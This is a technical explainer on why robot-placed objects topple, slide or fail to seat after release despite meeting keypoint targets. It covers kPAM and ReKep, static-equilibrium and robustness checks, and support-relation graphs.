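# Stable placement after release: when a robot meets its keypoint targets and the object still falls, slides or fails to seat

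## What a keypoint target says, and what changes when the gripper opens

In a pick-and-place task, a robot arm grips an object, carries it somewhere and releases it. On an assembly line, where every part has the same shape, a target pose (one position and one orientation) is enough to describe where the object should end up. Household objects vary too much for this. Mugs, for example, differ in height, width and handle, and a pose that suits one mug can place part of a larger one below the table top. Many systems therefore describe the goal with keypoints, which are 3D points with a fixed meaning on every object in a category, such as the centre of a mug's handle. A keypoint target specifies the positions, distances or directions that the keypoints must satisfy.

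The robot meets such a target while it still holds the object, but its owner wants the object to stay in place after the gripper has opened and the arm has moved away. The release is the moment in between, when the gripper stops exerting force on the object. Even if every keypoint is on target at that moment, the object can still fall over, slide off the shelf or drop past its hook.

### The upright mug

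The standard example is *kPAM* (Manuelli, Gao and colleagues, 2019), a system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to place mugs and shoes it had never handled before. To stand a mug upright, it uses two keypoints, the centre of the bottom and the centre of the top. The top centre is in the empty space at the mug's mouth, because a keypoint need not lie on the surface as long as every mug has one. A neural network locates both points in an image that records colour and depth.

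The unknown is a rigid transform $T$, a rotation plus a shift that carries the mug from where it lies to where it should go. The position constraint puts the bottom centre on the target point:

$$\lVert T\,p_{\text{bottom}} - p_{\text{target}} \rVert = 0$$

A cost takes care of the orientation. Let $v_{\text{mug}}$ be the unit vector from the bottom centre to the top centre, $v_{\text{target}} = (0,0,1)$ the upward direction, and $\operatorname{rot}(T)$ the rotation part of $T$. The solver then minimises

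$$\left(1 - \langle v_{\text{target}},\, \operatorname{rot}(T)\,v_{\text{mug}} \rangle\right)^2$$

The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so the cost is 0 for an upright mug and 4 for an upside-down one. A rigid transform has six degrees of freedom. The position constraint fixes three and the axis alignment fixes two, so the mug can still rotate about the vertical. Manuelli and colleagues left this rotation unconstrained in their shelf experiments, so the handle could point in any direction.

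Other tasks follow the same pattern. The task designer chooses the keypoints, an objective $f$ and constraints $g$ and $h$. An off-the-shelf solver then looks for the transform $T$ that minimises $f(T; p)$ subject to $g(T; p) = 0$ and $h(T; p) \le 0$, where $p$ is the set of detected keypoints. An ordinary pose target is a special case, since fixing the positions of three keypoints that do not lie on one line determines the whole pose. The advantage of keypoint targets is that they can constrain only the parts of the pose that matter for the task.

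Two of the available terms deal with surfaces. The half-space constraint

$$\langle n,\, T p_i \rangle \le b$$

keeps keypoint $p_i$ on one side of a plane with normal $n$ and offset $b$. If $n$ points down into the table, the constraint keeps the point above the table top and so guards against a solution in which the object penetrates the table. The point-to-plane cost

$$\left(\langle n,\, T p_i \rangle - b\right)^2$$

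grows as the keypoint leaves the plane in either direction, so it discourages solutions in which the object floats. For shoes on a rack, Manuelli and colleagues used both: all six keypoints had to stay above the rack, and the cost drew three of them down onto its surface.

In these formulas, "contact" means that a marked point lies on a plane. Neither formula includes forces or the surface between the marked points. Many mugs stand on a ring around a slightly hollow base. If an annotator marks the centre of the hollow, bringing that point exactly to table height would press the ring a few millimetres into the table.

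### What the gripper was supplying

An object at rest is in static equilibrium when the forces and torques on it sum to zero. Write each combination of force and torque as a single quantity $w$. While the fingers hold a mug against a shelf, the balance reads

$$w_{\text{weight}} + w_{\text{shelf}} + w_{\text{gripper}} = 0$$

While the gripper holds an object, it can make up whatever the weight and the shelf's support leave unbalanced, up to the strength of the grip. A robot can therefore hold a mug at a lean, or a box on one edge, indefinitely with every keypoint exactly on target. After release, the shelf has to balance the weight alone. It can push on the object but not pull it, and friction can resist sliding only up to a certain fraction of that push. If no combination of pushes and friction within those limits balances the weight, the object starts to move, even if its keypoints were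 exactly on target at release.

The kPAM optimisation has no counterpart to this step. Manuelli and colleagues assume a rigid object in a tight grasp, so that moving the gripper by $T$ moves the object by $T$, and their planned trajectory ends with the object at the target. The person who writes the target has to account for what the object does after that.

### Four ways for a placement to fail

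An object topples when it rotates over an edge of the support, like a bottle tipping off the rim of a tray. It slides off when friction cannot hold it and it moves along the surface, keeping roughly the same orientation. It is unseated when it comes to rest on the wrong surfaces or in the wrong fit, like a pot lid with one side of its lip on top of the rim. It is not hooked when the peg or hook that should carry its weight carries none, because the handle either missed it or slipped off.

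An object that topples or slides after release moves away from where the robot left it, and a mug that misses its peg usually drops as well. *From Instruction to Event* (Ju, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in a simulated household where the robot releases an object in an unstable pose and it falls off a small table. A crooked lid, however, is in equilibrium, so it stays in place until someone moves it, and its centre may be only a few millimetres from the target. A mug can likewise come to rest leaning against a rack with the peg outside its handle. Comparing the keypoints before and after release will reveal an object that has moved away, but detecting a crooked lid requires checking which surfaces are touching.

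Keypoint detection errors are a separate cause of failure, though the result on the table can look the same. The robot moves correctly for the keypoints it detected, but the actual keypoints are elsewhere. Grasping can add further error because the closing fingers often shift the object after the camera has imaged it. Manuelli and colleagues attribute most of their placement error to this shift. Measuring the object's actual keypoints at release shows which kind of failure occurred. If they are off target, the fault lies in detection or handling, but if they are on target and the object moves away anyway, better detection would not have helped.

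### Same keypoints, different outcome

A better rule on the keypoints cannot, in general, exclude the bad poses, because any such rule gives the same result for two objects whose keypoints are in the same places. If one of those objects stays and the other falls, the rule is wrong about one of them.

Two mugs can meet the same keypoint target even though only one of them stays on the shelf. Both mugs have the same height and width, and each stands with its bottom centre 1 cm inside the shelf's front edge, so that part of the base overhangs. One has a thin handle, and its centre of mass, the point at which its weight in effect acts, is almost on the mug's axis and so above the shelf. The other has a thick, solid handle that points outwards and moves the centre of mass 1.5 cm towards it. The centre of mass is then 0.5 cm past the edge, so the mug topples. The upright-mug target allows this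 because it does not constrain the handle's direction. If the handles differ only in thickness, adding a keypoint at the handle's centre would not distinguish the two mugs.

Two mugs of the same shape can also meet the same keypoint targets but differ in friction. On a draining board that slopes at 15 degrees, with the target axis tilted to match, a mug stays in place only if the friction coefficient is at least tan 15°, or about 0.27. A rubber foot may provide that where wet glaze does not. Geometry that the keypoints don't mark can also make a placement fail. A mug that has lost more than half of its foot ring keeps its bottom-centre and top-centre keypoints, but it tips towards the gap if the remaining ring no longer surrounds the point directly below the centre of mass.

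More keypoints would solve part of the problem. Enough of them on the base would describe where the object touches the shelf. Since keypoints need not lie on the surface, one could also define the centre of mass as a keypoint and require it to stay over the base, which would be a real stability condition. But a detector would then have to infer from the outside of a mug how thick its walls are and whether it contains coffee. Keypoints still could not express friction, because it is not a position.

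People design mugs to stand up. Almost all have a flat base or a foot ring, with the centre of mass low and close to the axis, and an upright mug needs no friction to stay in place on a level shelf. The properties that keypoints don't mark therefore vary little from mug to mug, and a mug that is upright with its bottom on the shelf is nearly always stable.

The kPAM shelf trials, now seven years old, support this. Manuelli and colleagues trained their detector on 21 mugs and tested the system on 40 others. The gripper could grasp 19 of the test mugs when they lay on their sides, so each of those had two trials lying down and two standing. The other 21 had two standing trials each, for a total of 118. A trial succeeded if the mug ended upright on the shelf with its bottom centre within 5 cm of the target, and 116 did. One failure resulted from inaccurate keypoints combined with a twist of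 the mug during the grasp. In the other, the robot placed a small child's mug upside down. The mug had been lying on its side with the handle hidden from the camera, and the detector confused the top with the bottom. The solver's solution was correct for the swapped keypoints. An inverted mug is stable on its rim, so a check based only on whether the object had stopped moving would have passed it.

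Neither failure was a correctly placed mug that fell over. The shoe trials were similar, with two failures in 100, both from bad detections. This is good evidence for mugs and shoes on flat, roomy supports, but not for much else. Small differences between objects begin to matter as the support gets narrower or the fit tighter; the same system succeeded in only half of its attempts to hang mugs with very small handles.

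### Keypoint goals written by language models

In kPAM, a person wrote the costs and constraints for each task. *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead has GPT-4o, a model that takes images as well as text, write them. A vision model first proposes candidate keypoints. GPT-4o then receives the camera image with these points numbered and writes each constraint as a short Python function of their positions. The constraint holds when the function returns zero or less. Some constraints apply at the end of a stage (the teapot's spout is above the cup) and others throughout it (the teapot stays upright). A solver recomputes the motion from the tracked points about ten times a second.

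The prompt divides the task of putting a red block on a blue one into three stages: grasp, align and release. However, its sample constraints come from pouring and folding, and none of them describes what should be true of a block after the gripper lets go. The motion model has a similar gap. Huang and colleagues assume that keypoints on a grasped object move rigidly with the gripper and that all other keypoints stay still, so the model always predicts that a released object will stay where it is. They intend this assumption only for the tenth of a second between solutions, and cameras update the true positions 20 times a second, so tracking could reveal a fall once it had begun. For tasks with more dynamics or contact, they suggest a learned or physics-based model.

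Their work accounts for stability in its scoring. When the robot stows a book in a gap on a shelf, the trial counts as a success only if a human operator judges the book steady after the gripper releases it. The robot succeeded in 3 of 10 trials with constraints from GPT-4o and in 6 of 10 with constraints written by people. Part of the shortfall therefore came from errors made before release, in choosing the points or relations.

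An outside test found the same weakness. In *ZeroMimic*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran ReKep on their own robot, with a person guiding the grasps so that poor grips would not affect the results. ReKep succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at closing a drawer, 4 of 10 at putting a bag of pasta into a drawer, and none at opening a drawer or pouring food into a pan. They trace most of the failures to wrong keypoints or wrong constraints. For the pasta, the language model picked two points in the background, took one for the bag and the other for the drawer, and set a goal of zero distance between them. Correct points would have fixed that failure, but the goal would still only have brought one point on the bag to one point in the drawer, without specifying orientation or support. A drawer's floor and four walls can make up for that omission in a way that an open shelf cannot.

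Keypoint goals remain in use. *Robo Harness* (Qu, Chen and Zhang, October 2026) gave a language model a small set of keypoint tools without training it for robot work. The model marks points on the camera image and specifies relations between them. It can make a point on the held object touch a point in the scene, line points up, set two planes parallel, or turn a line vertical. The software samples motions that satisfy these relations, discards those the arm cannot reach, and executes one. On ten simulated household tasks from the 2025 BEHAVIOR benchmark, the system had a mean score of 44.5%, against 34.8% for the best trained robot model in the comparison. It ran each task five times, with a human-written procedure for each task in the prompt.

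Qu and colleagues also offer a proof that keypoint constraints can express any spatial relation between a held object and a target object. Making two non-parallel lines on one object coincide with two lines on the other fixes their relative pose, provided each line has a direction. Without directions, a half-turn about the common perpendicular of the two lines also satisfies both constraints. This matters for placement because a line through a mug's two keypoints is just as vertical when the mug is upside down. The result holds with directed lines, but it concerns an object in a rigid grasp. It shows that keypoints can specify every pose, including poses that the object cannot keep by itself.

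The closest they come to addressing release is a written skill for putting things into containers, which tells the model to let go only after the object has settled inside. This is sensible advice for a box, because the floor and walls will hold almost anything that has reached the bottom. It would not be enough on a narrow ledge, where an object can be still only because the fingers are holding it up.

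## Checking that the object can hold the pose by itself

Before release, a planner can check whether a ledge will hold an object without the gripper. It leaves the gripper's force out of the force balance and looks for contact forces from the ledge that balance the object's weight. This static-equilibrium check needs the object's shape, its centre of mass and the friction between it and the ledge.

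### The equilibrium conditions

*Stable bin packing of non-convex 3D objects with a robot manipulator* (Wang and Hauser, 2018) uses such a check to decide where a robot can put the next item in a shipping box. The check begins with a list of contacts. Where two flat faces touch, the list only has to include the corners of the contact area, because pressure spread over that area has the same net effect as some set of pushes at its corners.

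Each contact $k$ has a position $c_k$, a unit normal $n_k$ pointing into the object, and a friction coefficient $\mu_k$. The unknowns are the contact forces $f_k$. If the object has mass $m$ and centre of mass $c$, and $g$ is the gravity vector, then at rest

$$\sum_k f_k + m g = 0, \qquad \sum_k (c_k - c) \times f_k = 0$$

The first equation balances the forces and the second the torques. The weight drops out of the second because it has no torque about the centre of mass. Each contact must also satisfy

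$$f_k \cdot n_k \ge 0, \qquad \lVert f_k^{\perp} \rVert \le \mu_k\,(f_k \cdot n_k)$$

where $f_k^{\perp}$ is the part of the force that runs along the surface. The first inequality rules out pulling, and the second is Coulomb's law of friction. Together they confine the force to the friction cone, which is centred on the normal and has a half-angle of $\arctan \mu_k$, or about 27 degrees for a coefficient of 0.5.

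All of these conditions are linear in the unknown forces except the friction limit, whose boundary is a circle. Planners usually replace the circle with a polygon, which turns the friction cone into a pyramid. The problem is then a linear programme, which solvers handle quickly even with hundreds of unknowns. The solver either finds a set of forces that meets every condition or shows that none exists.

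Nadeau and Kelly (2024) report in *Robustness Assessment of Static Structures for Efficient Object Handling* that a square drawn inside the friction cone's circular cross-section covers about 65% of it, and an octagon about 90%. The square allows only 71% of the real friction in its weakest direction. A true coefficient of 0.5 then acts like 0.35, so the check can reject a box that would in fact stay on a 20-degree slope. A pyramid drawn around the outside of the cone can instead accept forces that real friction cannot supply.

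An assembly that fails the check is certain to fall apart, provided the inputs are right and the friction pyramid has not excluded friction the assembly needed. Passing is necessary for stability but not sufficient, so *Finding All Stable Orientations of Assemblies with Friction* (Mattikalli, Baraff and Khosla, 1996) calls a pose that passes "potentially stable". The paper also shows that the orientations that pass form a single convex region, so an assembly that can balance at two different tilts can also balance at every tilt on the shortest path between them.

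### A box on a slope

With one object on one flat surface, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take a box whose base is 6 cm long, standing on a 15-degree slope. Let $W$ be its weight and $h$ the height of its centre of mass above the base. The slope carries $W \cos 15°$ as normal force, and friction has to supply $W \sin 15°$. Like the mug on the draining board, the box therefore slides unless

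$$\mu \ge \tan 15° = 0.268$$

A vertical line through the centre of mass meets the base at a distance $h \tan 15°$ downhill of its middle. The box topples if that distance is more than half the base, so to stay upright it needs

$$\tan 15° \le \frac{3\ \text{cm}}{h}$$

| Height of centre of mass | Friction coefficient | 3 cm / h | Weight line, downhill of middle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.5 | 0.300 | 2.7 cm | stays |
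| 10 cm | 0.2 | 0.300 | 2.7 cm | slides |
| 13 cm | 0.5 | 0.231 | 3.5 cm | topples |

All three boxes can meet the same keypoint target, but the linear programme fails for two of them, and the contact forces show why. For the first box, the downhill edge carries 95% of the normal force and the uphill edge 5%. With the centre of mass at 13 cm, the equations give 108% and −8%, so the uphill edge would have to pull the box down onto the slope. The sliding box has acceptable normal forces but not enough friction. If its friction coefficient stays at 0.2 once it moves, it slides about 30 cm in the first second.

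### Projecting the centre of mass

Many planners don't calculate the contact forces. They project the centre of mass straight down and accept the pose if the projected point lies inside the support polygon, the convex outline of the contact points. On a level surface this gives the same answer as the full calculation. The upward forces add up to the weight, and torque balance requires their average position, weighted by force, to lie directly below the centre of mass. Since none of these forces can be negative, that average can lie anywhere in the support polygon but not outside it. Friction cannot stop a box from tipping if it overhangs too far, because a force in the plane of the base has no torque about the base's edges.

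The same projection works on a flat slope if it follows gravity rather than the slope's normal, but it detects only toppling. The planner must also check that $\mu \ge \tan\theta$ for a slope of angle $\theta$, or it will accept a box that slides.

Checking that the centre of mass lies within the outline of the contacts, seen from above, is less reliable when the supports are at different heights. A uniform board leaning against a smooth wall at 60 degrees to the floor passes this test, but it slides down unless the floor's friction coefficient is at least 0.29. A mug hanging from a hook may touch it at only one or two points, which shrinks the outline to a point or a short line. An error of a millimetre can then make the test reject a mug that hangs safely below its support. The test also assumes that the support is fixed, so a heavy jar at the rim of a light tray can pass even though it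 will tip the tray over.

*Placeit! A Framework for Learning Robot Object Placement Skills* (Ferrad, Huber and colleagues, 2025) adds that the result depends heavily on the quality of the mesh, the net of small triangles that represents the object's surface. In the first sloping-box case, the weight line passes only 3 mm inside the downhill edge. If that edge comes from a mesh that extends 4 mm past the real one, the planner will approve a box that topples.

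Their other objection also applies to the force calculation. A pencil balanced on its point satisfies every equilibrium equation, but the slightest disturbance knocks it over. Ferrad and colleagues therefore shift the settled object slightly in a simulator, several times, and keep the pose only if the object stays nearly still afterwards. They chose the limit for "nearly still" by experiment and acknowledge that this makes the label "robust" subjective.

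### Piles

In a pile, every object has to balance. A book and the box below it push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so the same unknown appears in both objects' equations with opposite signs. The planner has to solve for the whole pile at once, because solving for each object separately could balance the book with one force and the box with another.

Wang and Hauser also require every intermediate arrangement to balance, since the robot builds the pile one item at a time. To find the contacts, they enlarge each scanned object by 3%, record where it overlaps its neighbours, and merge contacts that fall within the same 1 cm grid cell. They use a friction coefficient of 0.7 throughout.

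The plans were tested in a physics simulator with sets of ten household items and a box measuring 32 by 32 by 30 cm. The simulated robot released each item 1 cm above its planned position and waited 20 seconds before placing the next. Of 971 plans that had passed the checks, 768 (79%) ran to completion, compared with 17% of plans checked only to make sure that the items fitted without overlapping. This difference can't be attributed to the stability check alone, because the checked plans also had to be reachable for the gripper.

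The remaining 21% failed because an item fell out of place and blocked a later one. Wang and Hauser suggest that their check may overestimate stability, especially for balls, and that the short drop may have shifted items already in the box. Some of the overestimate could come from enlarging the object to find its contacts. A ball 10 cm across touches a floor at one point, but enlarging it by 3% produces a contact patch about 2.5 cm wide. With enough friction, a check that used the whole patch would judge the ball stable on a slope of nearly 14 degrees.

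### What the inputs cost

In *Stable Object Placement Planning from Contact Point Robustness* (Nadeau and Kelly, 2024), finding the contacts took 36 milliseconds per candidate pose on average, and solving for the forces took 82 milliseconds. Getting trustworthy inputs on a real robot is much harder than running these computations.

The planner needs the shape of both surfaces, including the underside of the object, which a camera usually cannot see while the object stands on a table. Even a good scan may not show where the surfaces touch. A four-legged stool on a hard floor often stands on three legs, and which three depends on differences of a fraction of a millimetre. Nadeau and Kelly therefore treat the true contact points as unknowable in practice. They use the corners of the contact area instead, and note that this is optimistic because friction resists twisting best at the corners.

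For a single object on a fixed support, mass doesn't affect whether the object stays in place, because doubling the mass doubles every force. In a pile, only the ratios between the masses matter. The centre of mass always matters, and a robot with a force and torque sensor in its wrist can measure it by lifting the object. A single reading gives only the vertical line through the centre of mass, so the robot has to tilt the object and measure again to find the height. In the slope example, this height alone decided whether the box with good friction stayed or toppled.

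Friction is the hardest input to obtain because it depends on both surfaces in contact. A robot with touch sensors in its fingers can estimate the friction between the object and its fingers, but not between the object and the shelf. Most planners assume a value. Wang and Hauser's coefficient of 0.7 would allow an object to rest on a slope of up to 35 degrees. Nadeau and Kelly assumed 0.5 between their wooden test blocks, which corresponds to 27 degrees, and expected even that to be too high. They recommend assuming a value below the nominal one when stability is critical.

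The planner can also repeat the calculation with pessimistic values for other inputs. The box that stays on the 15-degree slope would topple at 17 degrees, so tilting gravity by two degrees in the calculation shows that it is close to toppling.

### Balanced forces without rest

Even with perfect inputs, an object may move from a pose that passes the check. The linear programme shows only that some set of contact forces could balance the object, and the real contacts may produce a different set.

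Contacts usually introduce more unknown forces than the equilibrium equations can determine. A flat body with two frictional contacts has four unknown force components but only three equations. Pressing the contacts harder against each other, as when a person braces between two walls, adds forces that cancel out, so rigid-body mechanics can't determine how large they are.

Várkonyi and Or (2016), in *Lyapunov stability of a rigid body with two frictional contacts*, illustrate the problem with a seated hiker who wears a heavy backpack. The hiker touches the seat and the ground, and the combined centre of mass is behind the seat's point of support. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 at both contacts, Newton's laws and Coulomb's law of friction allow the hiker to sit still, jammed between the ground, which pushes the feet backwards, and the seat, which pushes forwards. The same laws also allow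 the feet to leave the ground and the hiker to tip over backwards.

*Stability characterizations of fixtured rigid bodies with Coulomb friction* (Pang and Trinkle, 2000) introduced terms for this distinction. A body is weakly stable if remaining at rest is one solution of its equations of motion, and strongly stable if it is the only solution. The hiker is only weakly stable. A search for balancing forces can establish weak stability but not strong stability.

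Várkonyi and Or prove that an equilibrium with this ambiguity is unstable in the practical sense. A body in a stable equilibrium stays close to its starting pose after any small enough disturbance and soon comes to rest. In an ambiguous one, an arbitrarily small disturbance can carry the body away. Even a strongly stable equilibrium can fail through a second mechanism that Várkonyi and Or describe, reverse chatter, in which the body rocks between its two contacts with growing impacts. Their analysis covers a body that moves in a plane on two contacts. *Experimental Verification of Stability Theory for a Planar Rigid Body with Two Unilateral Frictional Contacts* (Or and Várkonyi, 2020) reports the first experimental demonstration of the theory.

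A box on a single flat surface cannot jam itself in place, because its contacts can brace against each other only along the surface, and these forces don't affect toppling. The danger is greater for objects that touch surfaces facing different ways, such as a plate wedged in a rack or a tool leaning in a corner.

A common way to choose among the possible force sets is to assume that contacts deform slightly, like stiff springs. A spring under force $f$ stores energy proportional to $f^2$, and a system at rest tends towards low energy, so Nadeau and Kelly select the set with the smallest sum of squared forces. This gives the planner one plausible set but does not prove that the object will stay at rest. They state that only testing all possible solutions could guarantee stability.

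### Measuring the margin

A pose can also be strongly stable and still be a poor choice. If the box that stays on the slope weighs 500 g, a push of 0.15 N (about the weight of 15 g) down the slope at the height of its centre of mass topples it. Both this pose and the same box's pose on a level shelf pass the equilibrium check, although the box withstands about ten times as much force on the shelf.

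Earlier researchers, including Maeda and Arai in *A Quantitative Stability Measure for Graspless Manipulation*, proposed ways to measure the difference. Nadeau and Kelly's measure, static robustness, is the largest force one can apply at a given point in a given direction before any object in the assembly moves. It is the smaller of the limits for slipping and toppling.

For slipping, let a contact already carry a force with components $f_u$ and $f_v$ along the surface and $f_n$ along the normal, and let $e_u$, $e_v$ and $e_n$ be the components of the push's direction. A push of size $s$ brings the total force to the edge of the friction cone when

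$$\mu^2 (f_n + s\,e_n)^2 = (f_u + s\,e_u)^2 + (f_v + s\,e_v)^2$$

If no positive $s$ solves this, the contact can withstand a force of any size in that direction. Otherwise, an object's slipping limit is the sum of its contacts' limits.

Toppling happens about an edge of the contact outline. Let $q$ be a point on the edge, $a$ a unit vector along it, $p$ the point of the push and $\hat e$ its direction. The push that just overcomes the weight is

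$$s = \left| \frac{\left((c - q) \times m g\right) \cdot a}{\left((p - q) \times \hat e\right) \cdot a} \right|$$

and the edge with the smallest value sets the limit. The 500 g box on the slope would need a push of 1.1 N to slip but only 0.15 N to topple, so its robustness to that push is 0.15 N. Pushing twice as high up the box halves the figure, which is one reason why a sleeve or a retreating finger that brushes the top of a tall object can knock it over.

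The first version of the measure is a quick estimate that treats each object in isolation. The follow-up, *Robustness Assessment*, considers the whole assembly. For toppling, it tests every connected group of objects as if it were one solid block, because the upper part of a stack can fall together. For slipping, it adds the strengths of contacts that are side by side and limits the strength of a chain of objects to that of its weakest interface. For a robot carrying two assemblies, Nadeau and Kelly found that the method agreed with a physics simulator on how hard the robot could accelerate before something moved. When they put a second cube behind one that tended to topple, the assembly withstood 2.5 times the acceleration in that direction, but less from the sides because the extra cube raised the centre of mass.

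This accuracy takes computing time. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of objects, and computing the contact forces exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case. The method also assumes exact knowledge of shapes, poses and friction.

Nadeau and Kelly tested both versions on finding a stable place for a cube in six simulated scenes. The table gives search times for a planner that favours robust contact points and for the same planner choosing points at random. The "weakest point" is the smallest force that could disturb the finished assembly, averaged over the runs. The quick figures come from the first set of experiments and the exact ones from later runs of the same planner.

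| Scene | Difficulty | Search time, guided (s) | Search time, random (s) | Weakest point, quick (N) | Weakest point, exact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | one cube on a flat floor | 0.38 | 3.60 | 2.47 | 2.43 |
| Stack | mostly vertical surfaces | 1.51 | 120 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| Table | topples easily | 0.40 | 13.8 | 2.10 | 0.82 |
| Pyramids | few strong points | 1.71 | 18.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Sawteeth | no level surfaces | 2.86 | 10.4 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
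| Canyon | cube must span two objects | 1.30 | 9.85 | 0.72 | 2.28 |

The forces are useful only for comparison, since the simulated cube has edges 2 m long. The quick estimate is close to the exact figure in four scenes, but in the Table scene it is more than twice as high, a dangerous error because it overstates stability. A calculation that considers one object at a time misses that the cube can stand firmly on a tabletop that is itself easy to tip.

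In the Pyramids scene, two methods produced placements that passed an equilibrium check but differed in how much force they could withstand. The guided planner often put the cube off centre on its three supports, and the weakest point then withstood 0.42 N. A method derived from Wang and Hauser's packing work centred the cube better and reached 1.54 N on the quick measure, but it found no stable pose in Sawteeth or Canyon.

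Nadeau and Kelly also tested the quick version on a real arm, with ten wooden shapes they had glued together by hand. They planned 50 placements using an assumed density and friction coefficient. The robot failed to grasp the object in nine cases, found no usable path in four and made an error while placing it in another four. The assembly stayed up in all of the remaining 33. The planner had compared several candidates for each placement and preferred the most robust, which left some margin for errors in the models.

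In one build, the arm strayed from its path while placing the last object and pressed against a neighbouring one. According to the map, that neighbour could withstand unlimited force in the direction of the push, but the whole structure collapsed.

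## Stating which object must hold up which

A placement can pass the equilibrium check and withstand a moderate push but still be wrong because the wrong object is helping to support the one placed. Suppose a robot has to stand a mug on a shelf but releases it tilted past its balance point, and the rim comes to rest against a jar. The shelf and the jar together support the mug, so it stays in place, but it will fall if someone removes the jar.

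The fault can be harder to see in a stack. A robot has to put a green block on a red one, and a third block, a distractor with no part in the task, stands right beside the red block. All three blocks are 5 cm wide and equally tall. If the green block ends up 3 cm off centre towards the distractor, its centre of mass is past the red block's edge, and only the distractor keeps it from falling. Yet the green block is level and still, and its 3 cm error is within the 5 cm that the kPAM shelf trials allowed.

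The equilibrium check accepts both results because it tests only whether the forces balance, not which objects supply them. The goal can exclude these results only if it includes a support relation, a statement of which object carries the weight of which.

### Counting the load

Object A supports object B if A carries part of B's weight. The force balance already contains what is needed to work this out, since Wang and Hauser label every contact force with the two objects that touch there. Let $K(A,B)$ be the contacts between A and B, $f_k$ the force that A exerts on B at contact $k$, $\hat z$ the upward unit vector and $W_B$ the weight of B. A's share of the load is then

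$$s(A,B) = \frac{1}{W_B} \sum_{k \in K(A,B)} f_k \cdot \hat z$$

When B is at rest, the shares of everything that touches it add up to 1. An object lying on top of B has a negative share because it pushes B down.

For example, a robot might have to put a mug on a coaster 5 mm thick. The mug's base is 8 cm across and its centre of mass is 5 cm up. If one side of the base lands on the table and the coaster's edge touches the base 5 cm from that side, the coaster carries about 70% of the weight and the table about 30%. The mug leans by less than 6 degrees, which gives a kPAM orientation cost of about 0.00003 on a scale that goes up to 4. A goal that required only that the coaster support the mug would accept this placement, so the goal must also require that the table not support it.

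*Prioritized Planning for Target-Oriented Manipulation via Hierarchical Stacking Relationship Prediction* (2023) makes this distinction for robots that take objects out of clutter. In "stable support", one object carries another completely, so when a robot moves the lower one without rotating it, the upper one moves with it. The lower object is usually a container, such as a bowl. In "weak support", something else, possibly the table, carries part of the load. The mug in the example has only weak support from the coaster.

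Load shares are hard to obtain. A camera doesn't show contact forces, and rigid-body mechanics often leaves them undetermined. Most systems therefore replace the load with something easier to check.

### Two substitutes and where they go wrong

The geometric test counts A as a supporter of B if B is above A and touches it. It needs only shapes and poses, and it gives the right answer for ordinary stacks. It can fail for a mug that hangs from a hook with its base just touching a shelf. The test counts the shelf as a supporter even if the hook carries all the weight. If the test compares the heights of the objects' centres, it also misses the hook, because the mug's centre is below the hook's.

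The removal test checks whether B moves when A is taken away, usually in a physics simulator. It comes from research on unloading, where pulling out the wrong box can bring down the pile. *Support relation analysis and decision making for safe robotic manipulation tasks* (Mojtahedzadeh, Bouguerra and colleagues, 2015), which dealt with shipping containers, defined A as supporting B if removing A causes B to start moving. *Extraction of Physically Plausible Support Relations* (Kartmann, Paus and colleagues, 2018) adopted this definition.

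This test fails when several objects share a load. If a slightly flexible board rests on three trestles of equal height, one at each end and one in the middle, the middle trestle carries 62.5% of the board's weight. The board stays up without that trestle, so the test would not count the trestle as a supporter in a rigid-body simulation.

Under the removal test, an object can also count as supporting another without carrying any of its weight. Suppose a 60 cm board sticks out 35 cm past a table's edge, so that its centre of mass is 5 cm beyond the edge. A jar on the inner end, 20 cm from the edge, keeps the board from tipping if the jar weighs more than a quarter as much as the board. Without the jar, the board falls, so the jar counts as supporting the board even though it rests on the board and adds to the load. Kartmann and colleagues call this top-down support.

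The removal test is more useful for someone clearing the table, who needs to know that the board depends on the jar. For a placement goal, the load matters more. A robot told to put a mug on a coaster has failed if the mug is on the table with the coaster on top, even if the mug would tip over without the coaster's weight.

### Resting, hanging, leaning and covering

"On" covers several arrangements that hold an object in different ways. The position of the contacts and the direction of the force separate them.

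| Relation | Contacts on the supported object | Main force from the supporter | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting on | underside | upwards | above the contacts |
| Hanging from | inside of a handle, ring or loop | upwards | below the contacts |
| Leaning against | side or upper edge | sideways | between the foot and the side contact |
| Covering | edge of the cover, around an opening | upwards | above the opening |

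Whether an object rests on its supporter or hangs from it, the supporter carries its full weight. A disturbance can topple a resting mug, but a hanging mug swings back towards its original pose because its weight acts below the hook.

Defining support by load can miss leaning. The board in the previous section, which leaned at 60 degrees against a smooth wall, presses on the wall with a force equal to 29% of its weight. This force is horizontal, so the wall carries none of the weight, yet the board would fall if the wall were removed. A goal that forbids leaning must therefore exclude side contacts that push on the object, even when their load share is zero.

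Whether one object covers another depends partly on shape. A pot supports its lid as a table supports a plate, but the lid covers the pot only if it also closes the opening. An upside-down bowl can cover an orange without touching it, while the table supports both.

Earlier systems used coarser categories. Kartmann and colleagues cite work by Panda and colleagues that distinguishes support from below, support from the side and containment. *Semantic Robot Programming for Goal-Directed Manipulation in Cluttered Scenes* (2017) uses two relations, "on" and "in", depending on whether the supporting object's shape is convex or concave. Neither set of categories includes hanging.

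### From a scene to a support graph

A support graph has a node for every object and an arrow from each supporter to what it supports. Kartmann and colleagues build theirs from depth-camera images, without knowing any object's mass or friction. They merge several views into one cloud of 3D points, split the cloud into segments, and fit a box, cylinder or sphere to each. Then they enlarge the shapes by 10 mm to find contacts and place a separating plane between each touching pair. They treat the object below the plane as supporting the one above.

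If the plane is within 10 degrees of vertical, the objects stand side by side and the geometry doesn't show which one supports the other, if either does. The method marks such pairs as unknown.

A further step looks for top-down support. The software projects an object and its supporters onto the ground and computes

$$r_s = \frac{\text{area of the support polygon}}{\text{area of the object's outline}}$$

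If less than 70% of the outline has support, the object might depend on something lying on top of it, and the graph gets an uncertain arrow from the upper object to the lower one. The threshold is cautious because a camera image doesn't show how an object's weight is distributed. A uniform box with 60% of its base on a table would stay up by itself, but a box with its contents packed at the overhanging end might not.

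Kartmann and colleagues tested this on 14 scenes, mostly piles of household boxes. For the simulated scenes, they found the true relations by removing each object and recording what else moved. They marked the relations in the real scenes by hand. Precision is the fraction of reported relations that are true, and recall is the fraction of true relations that the method reports.

| Method | Mean precision | Mean recall |
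|---|---|---|
| Separating plane only | 86% | 87% |
| Side-by-side pairs counted as no support | 98% | 87% |
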